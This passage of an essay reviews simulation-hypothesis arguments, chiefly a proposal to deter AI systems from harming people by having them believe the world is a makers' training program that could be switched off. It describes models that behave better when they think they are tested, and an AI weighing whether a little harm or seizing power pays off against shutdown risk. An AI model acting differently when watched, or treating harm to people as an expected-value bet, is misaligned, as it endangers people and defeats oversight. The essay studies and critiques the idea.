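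Philosophy Bear draws a more attractive conclusion, that if we create simulated people, we should treat them well. If our makers are descendants who share our values, then how we treat simulated people is evidence of how our makers will treat us. This argument relies on a disputed theory of decision-making, under which people should do whatever would be the best news about their situation, even if doing it doesn't cause the good outcome. It also assumes that the makers are like us, so it wouldn't apply to makers like the paperclip machine. A much simpler reason to treat simulated people well is that they could suffer, no matter who made us.

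### A world built for training

Habdank (2026), in *A testable framework for AI alignment*, wants to influence AI systems through beliefs about makers. Some models behave better when they think they are in a test, so a model that believed somebody was always watching might always behave well. But he cites Hanson's advice as a reminder that believing in a simulation doesn't automatically make anyone kinder. He therefore specifies a purpose that would make harming people a bad idea, and calls the resulting set of beliefs Simulation Theology.

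In this story, our world is a training program. Engineers often train a robot by running thousands of virtual copies and pooling their experience in one control program, which they then load into a real machine. Similarly, each human life adds experience to a shared network that the makers will eventually use for work in their own world. The network learns only from what humans freely choose to do, so an AI that killed, controlled or standardised people would ruin the data. The makers might then switch the world off, and the AI with it. The AI couldn't supply the data in humanity's place, because the network doesn't learn from what AIs do.

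Human history contains plenty of harm that didn't end the program, so an AI might conclude that a little more would be safe. Habdank answers that the AI can't see where the makers' tolerance ends, so it should do no harm at all. He expresses the deterrent as an inequality in which the AI should drop a harmful plan if p × q × L > G. Here p is the probability the AI gives to the story, q is the chance that the plan would make the makers intervene or end the program, L is what the AI would then lose, and G is what it would gain from the plan.

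If p is 0.05, q is 0.1 and L is 1,000, the expected loss is 5, which is enough to deter a plan worth 1. If p falls to 0.0005, the expected loss is 0.05, and the plan looks worthwhile again.

But an AI that took this story seriously should consider other stories too. Perhaps the makers want to find out how machines seize power, and will end any program in which the machine doesn't try. If the AI thought this was equally likely and the stakes were the same, the two threats would cancel out. Pascal's wager has the same problem, because a different god might punish people who accept it.

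Habdank says he chose humanity as the world's purpose because that choice would protect humans. He doesn't claim to have discovered why the world exists, and he says developers should tell the AI this. This is honest, but it gives a clever AI little reason to believe his story over the others. He also wants the AI to have reasons besides fear, and hopes it will come to value human flourishing for its own sake.

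He warns that an AI might decide that suffering is useful training and start to cause it. He replies that the AI can see the harm but can't know whether the makers would value the suffering, so it should act on what it can see, like the bystander at the pond.

The paper reports no experimental results, but it proposes training versions of the same model on different material and comparing how they behave. One version would learn only that somebody is always watching, another would learn an equally elaborate invented cosmology with no bearing on good behaviour, and another would learn the rules without the story. Habdank says developers should prefer the rules if they work as well as the full story. The comparison would be a useful test of whether believing the story improves behaviour, but a good result wouldn't be evidence that anyone built our world for training.

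### Telling one purpose from another

Some facts about our world fit one purpose for making it better than another. For example, many babies die within days of birth. Makers who were training minds would presumably learn very little from such short lives, whereas makers who were copying real history would have to include them. Suppose makers training minds had a 10% chance of making a world with so many infant deaths, and makers copying history had a 90% chance. Someone who had thought the two purposes equally likely should now be 90% confident that the makers were copying history.

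Habdank could reply that training needs variety, or that nobody inside the program can know exactly what it needs. But the more worlds his makers might have built, the less we can learn about them from ours.

Careless makers should be easier to rule out. If they caused an obvious glitch in 5% of years, the chance of a century without one would be only about 0.6%. A hundred years of good records showing no glitches would therefore be strong evidence against such makers, unless they had edited the records or started the simulation recently with the records already in it.

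*Our Reality* predicts that the world would stop if humans somehow made certain that they would never build a superintelligence. If the world carried on for another thousand years after that, the hypothesis would look very unlikely. But people could not confirm the prediction, because nobody would be left to see the world stop.

The makers' purposes that best fit our world are also the hardest to tell apart. A historian studying the 21st century and a rescuer trying to bring back the dead would both want an accurate copy of the period. A good enough copy would also look just like a world nobody made, with the same earthquakes and tumours. So if we had makers of this kind, we could infer that they preferred accuracy to sparing us pain, but we couldn't tell whether they cared about us.

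A person who died and woke up somewhere pleasant would have much better evidence that the rescuer was real. But Drob points out that an afterlife could be another simulation, where the makers would also choose what she saw.
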